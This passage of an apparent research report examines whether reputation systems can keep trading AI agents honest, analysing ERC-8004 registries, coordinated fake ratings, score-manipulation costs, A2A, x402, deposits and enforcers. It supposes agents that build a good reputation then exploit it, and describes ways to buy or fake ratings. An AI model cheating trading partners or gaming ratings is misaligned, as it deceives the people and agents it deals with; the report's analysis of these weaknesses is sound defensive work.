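**Private noise.** In the gossip experiments, language-model agents always knew what their partner had done. If agents don't always know this, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's formulas predict that with g = 0.5, honesty disappears once p falls below about 0.89, unless agents can refuse to deal. The prediction assumes an infinite market, but an experiment with a few hundred agents and shared records might be enough to test whether the option to refuse makes such a difference.

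No agent in the gossip experiments could escape a bad record by taking a new name. It would be useful to know whether language models would notice this option if they had it, and whether they would start, without being told to, treating newcomers worse at first, as Friedman and Resnick's theory calls for.

**Long horizons.** Games lasted ten periods on average in Duffy and Ochs's experiment and 20 in Camera and Casari's, while each donor in Zhu and colleagues' experiment made four decisions. In 1,000 dealings with noisy records, partners would repeatedly have to decide whether to forgive a failure. An agent could also build a good reputation and then exploit it, which is hardly possible in four decisions.

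## What agent registries and logs provide in 2026

In the gossip experiments, every agent could read a permanent log that named the agent each message was about. Agents from different companies that trade with each other have such a log only if somebody builds it. The best-documented attempt is ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. A blockchain is a shared database where anyone can add entries for a small fee and nobody can remove them. ERC-8004 launched on 29 January 2026, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

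### The three registries

ERC-8004 has separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks. Xiong and colleagues describe how the first two work:

1. Anyone who pays the transaction fee can register an agent. The identity registry gives the agent a number and issues a token that the owner can sell. The token links to a file, stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's services and addresses. The owner can change the link later or leave it empty.
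2. Other accounts can rate the agent. The reputation registry stores a number and up to two tags that show what the number measures. The reviewer can also link to a longer report with proof of payment.
3. A reviewer can revoke its own rating. The registry marks the rating as revoked but keeps it. The agent cannot remove ratings, but anyone can add a reply, for example to show that the agent gave a refund.

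An agent cannot delete a bad rating, but it could pay the reviewer to revoke it, and revoked ratings don't count towards the registry's average. A careful partner would notice the revoked rating, but not that a victim had never left one, because ERC-8004 does not require an entry for every deal.

Sales of names are public too, and each sale clears the agent's payment address. But an owner could hide a sale by giving the buyer the private key that controls the token.

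The third registry is for checks of an agent's work. In a pre-launch draft from Ethereum, the agent's owner or operator has to request each check and name the validator that will carry it out. Unlike with a random audit, a dishonest agent could submit only its honest work and choose a lenient validator. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would make verdicts more reliable by replacing the single validator with a network of independent ones that is harder to bribe, but it would not make the choice of jobs random. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry in operation on the three blockchains.

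### Who may leave a rating

The rule on who may rate an agent became looser before launch. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required both buyer and seller to register, and the seller authorised the buyer to leave a rating when the seller accepted the task. The later Ethereum draft let unregistered buyers rate agents but still required the seller's signed permission. One contributor to the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, argued that this requirement "merely inhibits feedback" and does not stop fake reviewers. The version in use drops the permission requirement and bars only the agent's owner and authorised operators from leaving ratings.

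If buyers need a seller's permission to rate it, a dishonest seller can withhold permission from the buyers it plans to cheat. Without this requirement, anyone can praise or accuse agents they have never dealt with.

Allowing only paying customers to leave ratings would avoid both problems. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a settled payment. But a seller could pay itself from a second wallet, which would cost it money only if part of each payment went to someone else. With a 2% platform fee, for example, $100 of fake sales would cost the seller $2.

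### How many registered agents have a record

By 13 May, the three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents, but few seemed to offer anything. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but few of those files listed a service. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
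| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged as coordinated | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after filtering | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

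The second row probably overstates the number of working agents, because it counts services declared in the files, whether or not those services respond. The registries have kept growing since. *Independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, a dashboard from the data company ASPERN, shows 941,317 registrations, of which 22% have a readable file. It also reports that ASPERN contacted 2,579 agent hosts and only 683 answered.

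*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David's separate analysis of Ethereum up to 9 June, found that 95% of agents had no ratings. This matches Xiong and colleagues' count, as expected, since both used the same public data. Only 179 agents, or about 0.5%, had ratings from more than one client. Most ratings came from ordinary wallets, and agents seldom rated one another. OB-David notes that much of what agents do happens off the blockchain, so some may trust one another for reasons the ratings do not show.

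### Reviewers with the same funder

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. A shared source is evidence of common control but not proof, because unrelated people who bought their first tokens from the same exchange could also share a funder. A careful attacker could avoid being flagged by funding each wallet from a different source.

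Some of the patterns are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a single contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. At the median fee, the 800 ratings would have cost about $2. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder submitted about three quarters of all ratings.

After filtering, only about 6,000 of the 173,473 agents (3.5%) still had a rating. This undermines Friedman and Resnick's remedy for easily replaced names, under which established agents treat newcomers worse for a while. If nearly every agent looks like a newcomer, there are too few established agents for good standing to bring much benefit.

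Fake ratings did not always raise scores. Among agents that still had ratings after flagged reviewers were filtered out, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum but rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, manipulation was most common among the agents customers were likely to look at, those with a valid file and a listed service. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents in that group.

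Proof of payment did not help identify genuine ratings. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The registry does not check these claims.

### What it costs to change a score

The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with a single rating of

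(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that to 0.

Even if the registry limited ratings to 100, an attacker could raise the average to τ with

n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect scores. An agent with 20 ratings and an average of 80 would need 20 of them to reach 90, which would cost about five cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that one perfect score is typically enough. On Base, a rating costs $0.0027, while the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in payments.

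Honest ratings are also hard to compare because reviewers have used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, medians instead of averages, and a limit on how much one reviewer or group of linked reviewers can affect a score.

The standard requires anyone requesting a summary to specify which reviewers to count. This could keep out most fake praise, and it resembles the asymmetric scoring rules that start from agents the observer already trusts. But somebody has to decide which reviewers deserve trust, and Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems the standard relies on do not exist yet.

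### Agent cards and payments

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different developers find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent describes its skills in an Agent Card, a file published at a fixed address on its web domain. The protocol also handles authentication, messages and the progress of each task, and an agent can mark a task as rejected. Both agents can log a task by its identifier, but A2A has no shared log or ratings. De Rossi and colleagues proposed ERC-8004 as an addition to A2A because A2A assumes that the two agents already trust each other.

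Coinbase's x402 protocol handles payments. When a client requests a paid service, the server replies with the price. The client sends the request again with a signed payment, and a third party verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain. The public record shows who paid whom, how much and when, but not whether the seller delivered what it promised.

A public list of payments could still expose missing ratings by providing a count of dealings. This is difficult in practice because several agents can share one wallet, and x402 payments look the same as other transfers of this type.

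The Agent Commerce Protocol, which can take x402 payments, also publicly records each job's outcome and the names of both sides, much as the theory requires. A client opens a job that names the provider, the deadline and, optionally, an evaluator. The client's money goes into escrow, where neither side can spend it. If the job succeeds, the provider receives the money minus fees, and if it fails or expires, the client gets a refund.

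But partners cannot link these outcomes to an agent's ERC-8004 record. In Xiong and colleagues' data, none of the addresses that received money from escrow matched a payment address in the identity registry. Payments into escrow also don't show which job they are for. Of the 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 pointed to this shared escrow account.

### Names that lead to an owner

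Other projects try to connect agents to names that are harder to replace. The draft specification in Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* links an agent's name to a web domain, a certificate and a public log. Its example name includes a version number, which would help partners tell which version of an agent earned a record. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, took on the specification in November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). A domain raises the cost of a new name from a fraction of a cent to several dollars, which deters only small frauds.

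Identities on different blockchains also need linking. Only 0.4% of registered agents declared registrations on more than one blockchain, and their scores on BNB Smart Chain and Base were practically uncorrelated. An agent with a bad record on one blockchain can therefore start again on another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a single identity for each agent, which the owner cannot transfer but can link to the agent's registrations on other blockchains. Linking requires the owner's signature, so a dishonest owner could leave out registrations with bad records.

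The proposal also takes each agent's number from the last seven digits of its address, so there are only ten million numbers. In a market of a million agents, about 95,000 would share a number with another agent unless the system resolved such clashes.

Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* pairs the registry with a method for signing each web request, but a signature does not show who controls the key. In July, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf joined a project to show who is behind an agent (Constantin, 2026, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*).

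Standards bodies are at an early stage in their work on agent identity. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes sessions on the topic at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, including an exploratory one on tracing how agents delegate tasks. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person it acts for. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology sought comments in early 2026 on a project to apply existing identity standards to software agents. The project would produce guidance that is not legally binding.

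### Logs that the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to log events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest.

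Most agents that buy and sell ordinary services would probably not count as high-risk. Where the duty applies, the logs help firms and regulators investigate what went wrong, but trading partners have no general right to read them. Six months may also be too short for reputation. In the running example, a record of recent lies must cover 693 deals, so an agent would have to make almost four a day to complete them in that time.

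### Which requirements the systems meet

The next table compares the main requirements from the theory with what the three technical systems provide.

| Requirement | Result behind it | ERC-8004 | A2A | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting name tied to whoever gains | Friedman and Resnick: free names force newcomers to pay dues | No, new names cost only a fee | Partly, through web domains | No, only wallets |
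| Partner's label at the time | Clark and colleagues: without context, punishers can look like cheats | Not stored | No | No |
| Entries the subject cannot delete | Pei: agents with long careers that can delete entries almost always cheat | Yes | No shared log | Yes, but only payments |
| Random audits | Sugaya and Wolitzky: roughly 1.4% of dealings in the running example | None | None | None |
| Fast sharing | Sugaya and Wolitzky: gossip has to spread before lying pays | Yes, within each blockchain | No | Yes, but only payments |
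| Right to refuse a partner | Fudenberg and Wolitzky: raises the highest average payoff from 0.69 to 0.89 | Left to the agents | Yes | Yes, by not paying or not serving |

Partners could work out some of the missing labels from dated ratings on a blockchain. Nobody can remove these ratings, so anyone can reconstruct an agent's record as of a given day. To judge whether a refusal or retaliation was justified, an agent would look up the other side's record at the time. This works only if both sides are registered and the entry identifies them, but most reviewers on Ethereum are ordinary wallets without an agent's record.

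The most serious gaps are in identity and auditing, and faster or cheaper blockchains would not close them. Somebody has to verify operators when they register, audit randomly chosen deals and publish the results.

### Regular partners for large deals

When the stakes are too high for a market's records to keep agents honest, agents can rely on regular partners. Suppose the temptation to cheat is g = 2 and records are right 90% of the time. Under Fudenberg and Wolitzky's formulas, honesty is impossible in a large market where agents cannot refuse a deal. If they can refuse, the average payoff can reach 0.60, and two fixed partners who see the same record can reach 0.78.

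An agent can divide its dealings equally among 100 regular partners, so that it meets each of them once in 100 dealings. At δ = 0.999 per dealing, the discount factor between meetings with the same partner is about 0.90. If both sides can see when the other cheats, this is enough to deter cheating when the temptation is up to about 9.5. The firm gives up some choice of partners, but it no longer needs strangers to punish a cheat on its behalf.

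### Deposits

Deposits also work for agents that will not operate long enough for their reputation to matter. One contributor to the ERC-8004 discussion proposed that agents deposit more money to take on more valuable tasks. If independent validators upheld a complaint, the agent would lose part of the deposit, and some of that would go to the client.

The size of the deposit depends on the quality of the judge. Suppose the judge takes a deposit D from a cheat with probability d and from an honest agent with probability f. Honesty is worthwhile if

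D × (d − f) ≥ g.

With the error rates Sun and colleagues measured for VeriCUA on phone tasks, the deposit would have to be about 0.63 when g = 0.5, and an honest agent would lose an average of 0.075 per dealing to false verdicts. With the best language-model judge in Advani's study of false refund claims, the deposit would have to be about 10, and honest agents would lose 0.8 of the 1 they earn per dealing. If forfeited deposits go to the partner, honest agents get back on average what they lose, but partners then have a reason to make false complaints.

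Some disputes about computation are easier to settle. In another post on *ERC-8004*, a developer describes a system for computing jobs in which the client puts its payment in escrow and the worker puts up collateral. Anyone watching can challenge the result. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps. A proof of that step decides who loses their deposit. This does not work for a misleading description or bad advice, where there may be no single step to check.

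### Specialised enforcers

A market can also have enforcers that impose penalties directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020) examines how best to divide punishment between enforcers and the community. In its model, producers choose how much to contribute to one another, and an enforcer can harm a producer that contributes too little, at a loss to itself.

If enforcers can do enough harm to an offender with little enough loss to themselves, the best arrangement is for them to punish it once, as harshly as they can, and for everyone then to go back to cooperating with it. If everyone shunned the offender as well, enforcers would be willing to punish less. They accept the losses from punishing only because they benefit from future cooperation, and shunning reduces that benefit.

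Enforcers still answer to the community, because producers stop cooperating if an enforcer fails to punish an offender. For AI agents, the enforcer could be a platform that holds deposits and earns a fee on every deal. If it let cheats keep their deposits, traders could leave and the platform would lose its fees. Traders would then need reliable information about how one platform behaves, which is much easier to get than the same information about a million agents.

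Mistakes also do less damage under this arrangement than under contagion, because an accidental lie ends cooperation only if the enforcer also fails to respond. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that such enforcement does better than pure contagion even when producers see only their own dealings, as long as punishment is effective enough or players are patient enough.

If enforcers are less effective, the best arrangement combines their penalties with pressure from the community. An offender either makes amends by contributing more than others for one period or, where producers can exclude it, temporarily loses the benefits of cooperation. A platform that can take only small deposits would therefore still need a record of who has cheated, while one that can take large deposits could let a cheat return once it has paid.
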